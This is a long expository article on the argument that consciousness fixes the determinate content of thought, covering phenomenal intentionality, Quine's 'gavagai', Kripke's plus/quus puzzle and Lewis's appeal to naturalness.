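# Does consciousness fix what thoughts are about? The argument from determinate content

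## What it means for a thought to have determinate content

In the philosophy of mind, the argument from determinate content concerns what makes a thought about one thing and not another. Its defenders hold that people think about definite things, but that a complete physical description of a person would leave open what that person is thinking about. They conclude that conscious experience must settle it. The argument is one of several for the phenomenal intentionality theory, which holds that consciousness is the source of the mind's ability to represent anything.

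Suppose a woman sees a rabbit in a field and thinks that it is a rabbit. Her perception and her thought both have intentionality, which is the philosophical term for aboutness and has no special link to intending. Each represents something as being some way, and what it represents is its content. The content of her thought is that the animal over there is a rabbit, so the thought is true if the animal is a rabbit and false if it is a hare. The content of her perception is roughly that something brown and long-eared is sitting a few metres away, which is false if the thing is really a crumpled paper bag in poor light.

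There is also something it is like for her to see the rabbit, such as the brown against the green and the movement at the edge of her view. Philosophers call this the state's phenomenal character. Hardly anyone disputes that seeing has one, but it is much more contested whether thinking has one of its own, beyond the words she hears in her head and the pictures that come with them. A good part of the argument depends on that question.

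### Vague, hidden and indeterminate contents

A thought has determinate content when there is a fact about which content it has. The content need not be specific. The thought that some animal or other is moving in the hedge leaves open which animal, but there is still a fact about what the thought's content is.

A thought can be vague and still have determinate content in this sense. Suppose the walker thinks that the rabbit is old. No exact age separates old rabbits from the rest, and for some middle-aged rabbits there may be no answer to whether "old" applies. She is still thinking about the animal's age, not its weight. Some theorists treat a vague word as undecided among many slightly different sharp meanings, which would make vagueness a mild kind of indeterminacy. Defenders of the argument can grant this, because they are concerned with a more drastic kind, in which the rival contents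 are different thoughts altogether.

Ignorance of a thought's content does not make the content indeterminate. Nobody will ever find out the last thought of someone who died at Pompeii, because too little evidence survives. But the thought had a determinate content, and an observer who knew everything about that person would know what it was.

Content is indeterminate when there is no fact for such an observer to find. An odd rival to the walker's thought is that the thing over there is a collection of undetached rabbit parts, meaning a rabbit's parts while they are still joined together. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also such a collection. If the content of her thought is indeterminate between these two, there is no fact about which one she is thinking, so more evidence would not help us work it out.

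Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, distinguishes this outcome from another possible one, in which the walker's concept has a single content made up of many alternatives: rabbit, or collection of undetached rabbit parts, or momentary stage in the life of a rabbit, and so on without a clear end. There would then be a fact about what she thinks, but a very strange one. Pitt regards both outcomes as unacceptable, because the content of the concept seems plainly to be neither unsettled nor an open-ended list of alternatives.

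### The phenomenal intentionality theory

The phenomenal intentionality theory is the view that phenomenal character constitutes some content, and that all other content derives at least partly from such content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) distinguishes a weak, a moderate and a strong thesis.

On the weak thesis, some intentional states have their content purely in virtue of their phenomenal character. The walker's visual experience is an example. Anyone who had exactly that experience, even in a hallucination, would seem to see something brown and long-eared, and would be right or wrong depending on what was there. Many philosophers accept the weak thesis, including representationalists, who think that phenomenal states are a kind of intentional state.

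On the moderate thesis, every actual intentional state either has its content purely in virtue of phenomenal character or has it at least partly because of states that do. The strong thesis allows only the first option.

The moderate and strong theses differ over how to treat the walker's belief once she goes home and falls asleep. She still believes that there are rabbits in the field, yet there is nothing it is like for her to believe it. A moderate theorist can say that the sleeping belief has derived content, which it has only because it is related to states that have content in their own right. John Searle took such a belief to be a disposition to have a conscious thought; others appeal to its functional connections with conscious states, or to the content an ideal interpreter would assign it. Pitt, who defends the strong thesis, doubts that there are any unconscious thoughts to account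 for. On his view, states of a sleeping brain are no more thoughts than the states of a hard drive are photographs. Most defenders hold the moderate thesis, which is what "phenomenal intentionality theory" normally refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia does not count the weak thesis as a version of the theory.

It is still open which experiences would fix a thought's content. Sensory phenomenology is the phenomenal character of perception, bodily feeling, emotion, imagery and inner speech. Cognitive phenomenology is a supposed further kind, a phenomenal character of thinking that is distinct from all of these. Horgan and Tienson (2002), in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality*, try to make it noticeable with the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be heard as a remark about relatives who visit or about going to visit relatives. They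 observe that the sounds are the same both times but the experience as a whole is different, and they attribute the difference to what it is like to think each thought.

As Kriegel points out in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* (2013), a person can coherently accept the phenomenal intentionality theory and reject cognitive phenomenology, by holding that all phenomenology is sensory and that all content ultimately comes from it. The argument from determinate content is more ambitious. Its conclusion involves what may be called the phenomenal determination thesis, which Adam Pautz states in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* (2013). On this thesis, for at least some cognitive phenomenal characters there is exactly one content such that, necessarily, anybody who has that phenomenal character is thinking that content. The necessity is of the strongest kind, so no possible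 being, however it is built and wherever it lives, could have the experience and be thinking something else. The thesis does allow two people to think the same thing with different phenomenal characters.

The thesis also applies only to conscious, occurring thoughts, and usually only to part of what they represent. Narrow content is the content that any two subjects share if they are alike in all their intrinsic properties. Wide content depends partly on a subject's surroundings or history. If a distant planet had creatures that looked and behaved like rabbits but belonged to an unrelated species, a perfect duplicate of the walker living there would be thinking about those creatures, not rabbits, so that part of the content is wide. Pautz notes that because most defenders of the thesis regard phenomenal character as intrinsic, they usually claim only that it fixes narrow content. Thoughts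 about the number two are clear examples of narrow content. The stock example of the rabbit is less clear, because the walker and her duplicate share something closer to the thought that an animal of that familiar furry sort is nearby.

### The argument in steps

Pautz, who is a critic of the argument, has given it its clearest form. He draws it from several short passages by George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson. In slightly simplified wording it runs:

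1. People's thoughts and words generally have determinate contents.
2. The physical facts do not fix those contents.
3. If the physical facts do not fix them, then only cognitive phenomenology could.
4. So thoughts and words have determinate contents only if cognitive phenomenology fixes them. (From 2 and 3.)
5. So cognitive phenomenology fixes the contents of thoughts and words. (From 1 and 4.)

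The argument is valid. Let D stand for "there are determinate contents", P for "the physical facts fix them" and C for "cognitive phenomenology fixes them". Premise 1 is D, premise 2 is not-P, and premise 3 is "if not-P, then D only if C". C follows by two applications of modus ponens.

"Fix" means necessitate. Some facts fix the content of a person's thoughts if no two possible people could share those facts but differ in what they think. The physical facts in premise 2 include behaviour and dispositions to behave, the causal organisation of the brain, and the brain's links to its environment, all described without words such as "means" or "about". One complication is whether they also include the facts about consciousness. Graham, Horgan and Tienson (2007) set phenomenology aside when they say that the physical facts leave content open, which allows that consciousness may itself be physical.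 But they also recognise that, on a stronger reading, if no physical fact of any kind fixes content and phenomenal character does, then phenomenal character cannot be physical. They accept that their position may be "tantamount to dualism".

Premise 3 claims that experience is the only candidate left to settle content once the physical facts are ruled out, and that this experience is cognitive and not merely sensory. The argument needs both claims, because someone who thinks that sights, sounds and inner speech are enough to settle content could accept premises 1 and 2 but deny that cognitive experience is needed.

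Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the three premises. The next two sections cover premise 2, beginning with the case for it, which comes from W. V. O. Quine's puzzle about translating the word "gavagai" and Saul Kripke's puzzle about a deviant form of addition. They then turn to attempts to fix content without consciousness. If any of these attempts succeeds, premise 2 is false.

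Three further sections concern how cognitive phenomenology could fix a content at all, whether it could settle the infinitely many cases that a rule like addition covers, and whether it is fine-grained enough to distinguish similar contents. If cognitive phenomenology could not fix content, that would not directly refute premise 3. But premises 2 and 3 would then together imply that thoughts have no determinate content, so anyone who accepts premise 1 would have to reject one of the other two.

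The argument from knowing what one is thinking gives a separate reason to accept the conclusion, and it also bears on premise 1. The distinction between narrow and wide content affects how much of ordinary thought the conclusion covers. The report then examines premise 1 in the section on whether determinate content is an illusion of introspection. After that, the two sections on neural networks without consciousness cover what would follow for these networks if the argument from determinate content were sound.

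### Where the argument came from

The idea that consciousness is the source of aboutness is older than the argument from determinate content. Kriegel suggests that the intentionality Franz Brentano and his students debated from the 1870s onwards was phenomenal intentionality, and probably the only kind they recognised. The argument responds to a problem Quine raised in 1960 and another Kripke raised in 1982. Kripke considered whether a special experience might fix what a person means. According to Pautz, he took this idea seriously, though he pictured such an experience as a raw feel that is not in itself about anything.

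Searle was early to turn the first-person point of view against Quine, who had considered only patterns of stimulation at the nerve endings and dispositions to utter sounds in response. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), Searle replied that speakers do know what they mean, and that an account on which there is nothing to know must be wrong. In the early 1990s he added an argument structured much like Pautz's five steps. Every intentional state represents its object under some aspect, as when a person thinks of Venus as the evening star and not as the morning star. Searle argued that only consciousness, and no unconscious fact about a brain or its surroundings, could settle which aspect that is.

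Kriegel thinks Brian Loar's 1987 paper "Subjective Intentionality" may be the first explicit published discussion of phenomenal intentionality in English-language analytic philosophy. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* (2003), which had been circulating since the late 1990s, Loar imagines an isolated brain that is a physical duplicate of one's own. Its thoughts would seem to it to be directed at things, just as one's own do, whatever they in fact referred to. Loar called this directedness "purporting to refer" and held that causal and social relations determine reference itself. He was mainly defending narrow content, and he placed phenomenal intentionality in perception and other sensory states, so he is a source for the general theory more than for premise 3.

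Horgan and Tienson use cognitive phenomenology to argue directly against Quine. Their main target is what they call separatism, the view that sensations have phenomenal character but no aboutness and thoughts have aboutness but no phenomenal character. In arguing against it, they say it is plainly false that a person thinking that rabbits have tails might equally be thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. What it is like to think the first, they say, differs from what it is like to think the second. At this stage they rely on introspection alone and do not try to eliminate rival accounts.

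Galen Strawson argued in *Real intentionality* (2004) and *Real Intentionality v.2* (2005) that intentionality requires consciousness. Theories that try to explain intentionality without experience usually start from the fact that effects carry information about their causes. But this is true of every effect, so if it makes a photograph about its subject, it also makes the flight of a football about the kick. Strawson adds that anything with aboutness in this sense has far too much of it, perhaps an infinite amount. By 2010 he was claiming outright that cognitive experience answers Kripke's problem.

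Graham, Horgan and Tienson's 2007 version of the argument has premises and works by elimination. They first deny that the physical facts single out one right answer about what a thought is about, and then say that phenomenal character does. In a 2012 paper, Horgan and Graham described a detailed account of how it does so as "an agenda item for the future". Ben White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* (2020), agreed that the claims so far had been largely programmatic. He tried to give a more specific account for perception, in which attention and the grouping of visual elements shape both an experience and its content.

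Pitt takes the most uncompromising position in his 2024 book. He identifies the contents of concepts with types of experience, so on his view the walker can tell by introspection that she is thinking of a rabbit and not of its undetached parts. Horgan and Tienson accept wide content alongside narrow content, but Pitt rejects wide content entirely.

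## Why physical facts seem to leave meaning open

Quine and Kripke both presented their puzzles as being about language, and philosophers later applied them to thought. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine describes a linguist among people whose language is unknown to him. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke starts from a simple addition problem. Neither was trying to show that meaning depends on consciousness. Quine concluded that there is often no fact about what a word refers to. Kripke was presenting a paradox that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work but did not endorse.

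### Translating "gavagai"

Quine imagines a linguist who wants to translate the language of a people no outsider has met, without help from an interpreter or a related language. Quine calls this radical translation. The linguist can observe only what happens around the speakers and what they do and say in response. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a tentative translation.

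The linguist tests his translation by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting whether speakers agree or disagree. To find out which sound means "yes", he can repeat people's own remarks back to them, since they will mostly agree with those. Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence by the sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree with it and those that would prompt disagreement. He uses stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. If speakers agree to "Gavagai?" exactly when English speakers would agree to "Rabbit?", the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning. Quine regards the claim that they match as an ordinary scientific hypothesis, which may be right or wrong.

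But to write a dictionary, the linguist also has to say which things the word "gavagai" applies to. Undetached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, and so is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the animal's life. Speakers would therefore agree to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whether the word applied to rabbits, parts or stages. Quine adds that the word might name one scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or the abstract property of being a rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at parts and a stage of it.

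It might seem that one more question would settle the matter. An ear and a foot are different parts but can belong to the same rabbit. So the linguist could point at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, then surely the word means "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit part". The difficulty is that he has to ask the question in the speaker's language, so he must already have decided which expression in that language means "is the same as". Suppose he has found a likely candidate, "osa". Three translation manuals then fit the speaker's answers equally well:

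| Manual | "gavagai" | "osa" | Answer when he points twice at one rabbit | Answer when he points at two rabbits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | rabbit | is the same as | Yes | No |
| B | undetached rabbit part | is part of the same animal as | Yes | No |
| C | rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | Yes | No |

On manual B, the speaker has said that the ear and the foot are parts of the same animal, which is true. Asking how many gavagais are present also fails, because a defender of manual B can translate the speaker's word for "two" as "parts of two animals". Quine argues that the translations of identity words, number words, plurals and articles depend on one another, so a change in one can make up for a change in another. He calls the linguist's decisions about how to translate them analytical hypotheses.

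Any working linguist would choose manual A, on the principle that people are more likely to have a short word for a conspicuous whole than for its parts. Quine accepts this as a practical rule, but he says that the linguist who follows it is assuming that the speakers are like him, not discovering a law about how people speak. The problem also arises within our own language. With enough ingenuity, Quine says, we could reinterpret our neighbours as holding views we had never imagined, and the new interpretation would still fit everything they are disposed to say.

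Quine did not produce a complete rival manual for any language, which he said would mean doing the whole work of translation a second time. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) summarizes Quine as claiming that dividing the world into rabbits, rabbit stages or rabbit parts makes no significant difference to which sentences count as true. The "osa" example shows how this works for questions about identity, but Quine only presumes that similar adjustments are available throughout a language. A second argument, from permutations, supplies the missing proof.

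### Changing the reference of every word

In later work Quine generalised the idea with proxy functions. A proxy function pairs every object with a stand-in that no other object shares. In one of his examples, each physical object's stand-in is the rest of the universe. Hilary Putnam developed the same idea in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). When the stand-ins are the original objects in a different order, the pairing is a permutation.

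Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are sitting round a table, with Ben on Ann's left, Cal on Ben's left, and Ann on Cal's left. Ann and Ben have red hair and Cal does not. A tiny language contains their three names and the predicate "has red hair". On the standard interpretation, the names refer to their usual bearers and the predicate applies to Ann and Ben.

On the rival interpretation, each name refers to the person on the left of its usual bearer. "Ann" refers to Ben, "Ben" to Cal and "Cal" to Ann. The predicate applies to anyone sitting on the left of a red-haired person, which means Ben and Cal. Every word in the language now has a different reference, but the sentences come out as follows:

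| Sentence | Standard interpretation | Rival interpretation | Truth value on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Ann has red hair" | Ann is one of Ann and Ben | Ben is one of Ben and Cal | True |
| "Ben has red hair" | Ben is one of Ann and Ben | Cal is one of Ben and Cal | True |
| "Cal has red hair" | Cal is one of Ann and Ben | Ann is one of Ben and Cal | False |

The same method works for any language with names, predicates and the usual logical words. Let π be a permutation of all the things the language is about. A name that referred to r now refers to π(r). A predicate that applied to the things in a set E now applies to the things in E′, which contains π(x) for every x in E. Because π never sends two things to the same place, r is in E exactly when π(r) is in E′, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Predicates that relate several things, such as "admires", work the same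 way with pairs. Sentences with "not" and "and" get their truth values from simpler sentences. "Everyone" and "someone" still range over the same people, since the permutation only shuffles them. So every sentence keeps its truth value.

This doesn't depend on who happens to have red hair. If Cal dyes his hair red, "Cal has red hair" becomes true on the standard interpretation. It also becomes true on the rival one, because "Cal" refers to Ann there, and Ann is now sitting on the left of a red-haired person.

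Putnam shows that "cat" could refer to cherries in our world while the sentence "A cat is on a mat" kept its usual truth value in every possible world. He reinterprets "cat" and "mat" differently in three kinds of world. In worlds like ours, where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. In worlds where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual application. In worlds where no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks. The sentence is true in the first two kinds of world and false in the third, because no cherry is on a quark, so its truth value is the usual one in every case.

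The proof shows that we cannot work out what words refer to from the truth values of whole sentences, even if we know them for every possible situation. Nor can we work it out from the sentences that people are disposed to accept, since the rival interpretation does not change those. An obvious reply is that "Ann" refers to Ann because Ann's presence, not Ben's, leads people to use the name. This reply relies on a relation between a word and a thing, which the proof does not cover. Other replies appeal to grammar, to biological function, or to some interpretations being more natural than others.

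### Plus and quus

Kripke's puzzle begins with someone who has never added a number as large as 57. The figure is arbitrary, but everyone has done only finitely many sums, so there is some such limit for each of us. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because what she has always meant by "+" is not addition but a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

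x quus y = 5, otherwise

Since 68 is not less than 57, 68 quus 57 is 5. Plus and quus give the same answer whenever both numbers are less than 57, so every sum she has ever done fits both.

The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but asks whether "+", as she used it, stood for addition. He also grants that her memory and arithmetic are perfect, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains. Kripke calls the quus hypothesis wild and no doubt false, but points out that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. The sceptic asks about what she meant in the past because he needs words with settled meanings now to state his case. Once he has shown that nothing settled what she meant then, the same reasoning applies to what she means today.

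The puzzle also arises outside arithmetic. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* cites Kripke's word "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is there. If someone has never been there, their past use of "table" fits both tables and tabairs. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen accordingly treats the problem as applying to all linguistic expressions.

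Her past use of "+" fits both functions, so it cannot be the fact we are looking for. Saying that she was following a rule, and not just collecting examples, does not supply that fact either, because she never told herself that 68 + 57 is 125. In a passage Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke says that he had given himself only finitely many examples of the function he had in mind. Those examples do not determine the answer in new cases.

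The sceptic can also reinterpret a general instruction she may have had in mind. To add x and y, the instruction might be to count out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, push them together, and count the result. But she has also applied the word "count" to only a limited number of heaps, and the sceptic suggests that by "count" she meant quount. To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless it came from joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" in turn, the sceptic will reinterpret the words of that explanation.

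A mathematical law seems more promising, but it rules out quus only if "all numbers" in the law means every number. Addition satisfies the rule that x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 for all numbers, and quus does not, since 3 quus 57 is 5 but (3 quus 56) + 1 is 60. Even if she has always accepted the law, she has only checked it for small numbers, and the sceptic can say that her "all" covers only those. The defender of manual B made the same kind of move with "osa", changing the meaning of one expression to protect an odd reading of another.

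Appealing to the simplicity of plus does not answer the sceptic, who is asking what the fact that she means plus consists in. Kripke agrees that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses when there is a fact about which is true and we do not know it. Someone could instead hold that meaning plus consists in plus being the simplest function that fits her use. Simplicity would then be part of what constitutes meaning, not evidence for it, which is close to David Lewis's appeal to naturalness.

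### Why dispositions do not settle it

A better answer appeals to what she would say as well as what she has said. A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, she may have been disposed to answer "125" to "68 + 57" before anybody asked her. If meaning plus by "+" is being disposed to give sums, then she meant plus. This rules out quus as Kripke first defines it, since on this view someone who meant quus would have been disposed to say "5".

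Kripke replies that her dispositions are finite too. Jackman points out in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that some numbers take longer than a lifetime to read out. A person who read two digits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would get through about six billion digits. A computer could go further, but no computer could store a numeral with 10^100 digits, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So there are pairs of numbers that nobody could ever add, even with a machine.

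The sceptic can now define a function that gives the sum for every pair of numbers that somebody could add, and 5 for every other pair. Replacing 5 with 6, 7 or any higher number gives an endless series of such functions, which Pautz calls quus₁, quus₂, quus₃ and so on. Asking people to do more sums can rule out the original quus but not these functions, because they agree with addition wherever any human being has a disposition to answer. Some enormous numbers have short names, so we can all add 1 to 10^(10^100), and these functions give the ordinary sum there too. They depart from it only for pairs of numbers that have no description short enough for anybody to use.

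Kripke objects to the suggestion that she would give the right answer if she lived long enough and had a big enough brain, because we have no idea what someone with such a brain would do. She might go mad, or begin to follow a rule like quus. We could stipulate that she would also carry out her intention to add, but that assumes the fact we were trying to explain.

Jerry Fodor thought that this objection proved too much. In *A Theory of Content* (1990) he pointed out that physicists state laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would happen if real gases met the ideal conditions. This is a fair point against Kripke's demand for a full description of the imaginary adder. The physicalist can also point out that people add by following a short procedure, with a table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, rather than by remembering the answer to every sum. The procedure sets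 no limit on the size of the numbers, and an idealised adder is one that keeps following it.

The sceptic's best reply is that a real person follows the procedure only up to a point, beyond which she tires, forgets or dies. If we call this a failure, we are assuming that her procedure has no upper limit. If it did have a limit, the physical events would be the same and nothing would have failed. Kripke makes the same point about calculators. Every calculator is finite and can break down, and which of its outputs are malfunctions depends on what its designer meant it to compute. I think Kripke's case against dispositions depends mainly on whether a physicalist can distinguish the procedure from its breakdowns without relying on facts about meaning.

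Mistakes raise the same issue even with numbers small enough for people to add. Suppose a man regularly answers 10 to "6 + 5", 11 to "6 + 6" and 12 to "6 + 7". We would naturally say that he means addition and keeps getting it wrong. On the simple dispositional view, however, he means whatever function his answers fit, so he is correctly computing some other function. To count the answers as errors, the theorist has to leave them out when working out what he means. But it is unclear how to decide which answers to leave out without already knowing that he means addition.

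Kripke thought these objections reflected a more basic one, that dispositions are facts about what a person would say, whereas meaning addition by "plus" determines what she should say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning has such normative consequences. The argument from determinate content does not need this claim, since the problems of finitude and error do not depend on it.

Kripke's reasons for denying that a special experience could settle the matter bear more on premise 3 than on premise 2. He also considers the view that meaning plus is a basic fact, one we cannot explain in other terms. He admits that this view may be irrefutable but calls it desperate. Such a fact would not be physical, so the view does not help anyone deny premise 2.

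### What each puzzle shows if it succeeds

Papic notes in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* that Kripke himself linked his puzzle to Quine's, and that philosophers have often remarked on how similar they look. Papic lists both with several other indeterminacy problems, but warns that one solution might not fit them all. A simple mathematical difference supports this warning. A permutation never changes the truth value of a sentence, but replacing plus with quus makes "68 + 57 = 125" false. Relabelling the numbers couldn't turn plus into quus either, because adding 57 to two different numbers always gives two different answers, while 3 quus 57 and 4 quus 57 are both 5.

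So solving one problem would not solve the other. Even if we knew that "68" refers to 68 and "57" to 57, "+" could still stand for either plus or quus. And even if we knew that "+" behaves exactly like addition, "7" might still refer to 8 and "8" to 7, provided that we reinterpreted "+" to match.

If Quine's rabbit example and the permutation argument succeed, the facts about which sentences people accept and when those sentences are true do not fix what any single word refers to. Whole sentences could still have settled truth conditions, and Quine thinks that the sentence "Gavagai" has an objective stimulus meaning. He also makes the bolder claim that two equally good translation manuals could translate a theoretical sentence, such as "Neutrinos lack mass", in ways that are not even roughly equivalent. The rabbit example does not support that claim, because its rival translations are true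 in the same situations.

Some philosophers hold that the content of a thought is just the set of possible situations in which it would be true. On their view, the thought that a rabbit is there and the thought that undetached rabbit parts are there have the same content, so the example leaves nothing for consciousness to settle. Pautz notes that philosophers widely reject this view. One reason is that it gives all truths of arithmetic the same content, since they are all true in every possible situation.

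Kripke's puzzle is about how anything finite could settle the correct use of a word in endlessly many new cases. If his argument succeeds, its consequences are much worse than those of Quine's. There would be no fact about whether any new use of a word agrees with what the speaker meant by it, as well as no fact about which of several things the word refers to. In Kripke's words, there would be "no such thing as meaning anything by any word". He finds this intolerable. The answer he attributes to Wittgenstein stops looking for such a fact and instead describes when members of a community are entitled to say that somebody means plus.

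The two puzzles also differ in which facts they start from. Quine begins with dispositions to speak, but premise 2 covers all the physical facts, including what happens in the brain. He considers a bilingual whose nervous system pairs each sentence with one translation, and replies that another bilingual could have a different pairing in her nerves and still say all the same things, except when translating. This shows that behaviour does not fix the pairing, but not that the neural facts leave it open, because someone who thinks that meaning depends on the brain could say that the two bilinguals mean different things. Quine later went further and claimed that both manuals are compatible with the same distribution of elementary physical states. Kripke's sceptic, by contrast, allows any fact from the outset, including facts about the mind.

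The puzzles apply to thought if thinking involves states that stand for things, as words do. A brain state that the walker has when she sees a rabbit also occurs when she sees undetached rabbit parts. A state that she uses in adding has been involved in only finitely many additions. Papic observes that although Kripke was concerned with linguistic meaning, his arguments also threaten theories of mental content.

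### Why the problem is not a lack of evidence

Psychologists who cite Quine often have a different problem in mind, which is how a child can learn a word that could have infinitely many meanings. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, show mathematically that this is possible. Their ideal learner hears a word on many occasions, lists the plausible meanings each time, and crosses out any that are missing from a later list. If the true meaning is always on the list and every other meaning has some chance of being left off, the learner can, under quite weak conditions, identify the true meaning in a finite time, even if each list is infinitely long.

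But "undetached rabbit part" fits every situation that "rabbit" fits. The learner can rule it out only if something other than the situations makes it less plausible, and Blythe and colleagues accept that this is Quine's real point. A bias towards whole animals would explain how children come to agree with their parents, but not, by itself, what makes it true that the parents are talking about rabbits. Quine says of the linguist's dictionary entries that there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

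Noam Chomsky objected that translation is in the same position as any science, since physicists also go beyond their evidence and we do not conclude that there are no facts in physics. Quine replied that the choice between translation manuals would remain open even if we knew the whole truth about nature. This is a stronger claim than that our evidence is incomplete. It is also very close to premise 2, so it will not persuade a critic who doubts that premise.

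Most readers of Kripke's case agree that the sceptic doubts that anything makes it true that someone means plus, and asks how we know only to raise that doubt. Hannah Ginsborg has argued that the sceptic needs a question about justification to conclude that there is no such fact. *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* defends the usual reading against her. On both readings, the sceptic's conclusion is about what the facts are.

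Both arguments might still confuse what we can know with what is the case. Scott Soames objected in 1997 that Kripke moves too quickly from saying that we cannot deduce what someone means from the physical facts to saying that those facts do not necessitate it. Water is necessarily H₂O, but nobody could have deduced this just by thinking about the word "water". Perhaps facts about her brain and surroundings likewise necessitate that she means plus, though we cannot see this by reflection. If so, premise 2 is false.

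Pautz's way of stating the puzzle challenges this reply. He says that if the physical facts necessitate that she is thinking about plus and not about quus₁ or quus₂, we should want an explanation of how they do so. Chemistry provides such an explanation for water. But asking for an explanation doesn't prove that none exists, and Pautz himself complains that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither give a general reason why all the physicalist answers must fail nor rule them out one by one.

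## Answers that do not appeal to consciousness

Philosophers who reject premise 2 have tried to show how physical facts fix content. Lewis looked for the interpretation that makes the best sense of a person as a whole. Others look for a relation, such as a causal law or a biological function, between an individual brain state and what it represents. In 1989, Paul Boghossian instead granted that physical facts do not fix content, but denied that this leaves consciousness as the only candidate.

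### Lewis's best interpretation

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and having to work out what he believes, wants and means. He was asking how the physical facts about Karl make the other facts true, not how an investigator could discover them in practice. He answered that Karl believes and wants whatever the best overall interpretation assigns to him, and that a few general principles define "best". Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, called his original question too individualistic, because it also matters what the same brain states do in others of Karl's kind.

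*Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) illustrates the principles with Mary, who orders mushroom soup. People typically do what would serve their desires if their beliefs were true, so perhaps Mary wants mushroom soup and believes that ordering it will bring her some. But this principle also allows that she wants a saucer of mud and believes that ordering mushroom soup will bring her that. A further principle is that people with working eyes mostly form true beliefs about what is in front of them. When the bowl arrives, then, Mary believes that it contains soup, and she would complain if she had wanted mud.

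Suppose, though, that she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and believes that this soup will do so. She would see the same thing either way, and her behaviour doesn't settle which interpretation is right. On the sensible interpretation, she is 99 per cent confident that the soup will stay soup. She gives a value of 10 to soup that does and 0 to soup that becomes a kangaroo, so the expected value of ordering is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9. On the perverse interpretation, the confidences and values are both swapped, so she is 99 per cent confident that the soup will become a kangaroo and values that outcome at 10. The expected value is still 9.9, so she orders the soup on either interpretation.

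Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, saw that this trick is general. If a person would have the same evidence and behaviour in two possible worlds, an interpreter can swap those worlds throughout her beliefs and desires, and the interpretation will still fit. He therefore added a constraint. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that sharing them makes things more alike objectively. Physicists discover the perfectly natural ones, such as charge. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) ranks the rest by the length of the chain of definitions that connects them to the perfectly natural ones, which is long for cats and pencils and far longer for gerrymandered properties. If two interpretations fit equally well, the one with the more natural contents is correct, whether or not anyone intends this or has heard of it.

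### Why plus beats quus

Lewis applied the idea to the intentions of the woman in Kripke's puzzle. When she sees "+", she intends either to add or, as Lewis put it, to quadd. To define quus, we have to define addition and then say where quus differs from it and what result quus gives there. This makes quus less natural than plus by one disjunction. Since both intentions fit everything she has done, she has the more natural one, which is to add.

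The same reasoning rules out quus₁, quus₂ and the rest of that series, which dispositions could not exclude, because their definitions also contain addition plus an exception. Schwarz notes that Lewis made a similar proposal in 1992 about sentences too long for anyone to use. On that proposal, use settles the meanings of ordinary sentences, those meanings settle the rules of the language, and the most natural rules settle the meanings of the longer sentences.

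The man who regularly answers 10 to "6 + 5" is a harder case. Interpreting him as meaning addition is more natural but fits his answers less well. Lewis held that naturalness and fit trade off against each other, but he never said how much misfit a gain in naturalness can outweigh. It is also unclear whether his ranking extends to arithmetic at all. The length of a definition depends on which terms we start from, and it is hard to see how the basic properties of physics could show that addition is a better starting point than quus. Williams (2007) grants Lewis this point for the sake of argument in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*.

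### Whether rabbits beat undetached rabbit parts

Lewis thought things, as well as properties, could be more or less eligible. His example is a cat called Bruce and a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. We refer easily to Bruce and hardly at all to the chunk, because the density and chemical make-up of matter change abruptly where Bruce ends, and because he is a centre of causes and effects in a way the chunk is not.

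By this test a rabbit does better than most undetached rabbit parts. A rabbit has a sharp edge where its fur meets the air, but its ear has no sharp edge where it joins the head. "Undetached rabbit part" also seems to need a longer definition, since we explain it by mentioning rabbits. And manual B has to translate "osa" as "is part of the same animal as", a more complicated relation than identity.

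Rabbit stages are a stronger rival to rabbits. A momentary stage of a rabbit has the same edges in space as the rabbit. Many philosophers, Lewis among them, think that a lasting thing is a sum of its stages. If they are right, a definition that starts from physics might define the stages first, then define a rabbit as a series of stages joined by the right relation. Rabbit stages could then be as natural as rabbits, or more so. Even the relation that manual C needs for "osa" would add no complexity, because we would already need it to define rabbits.

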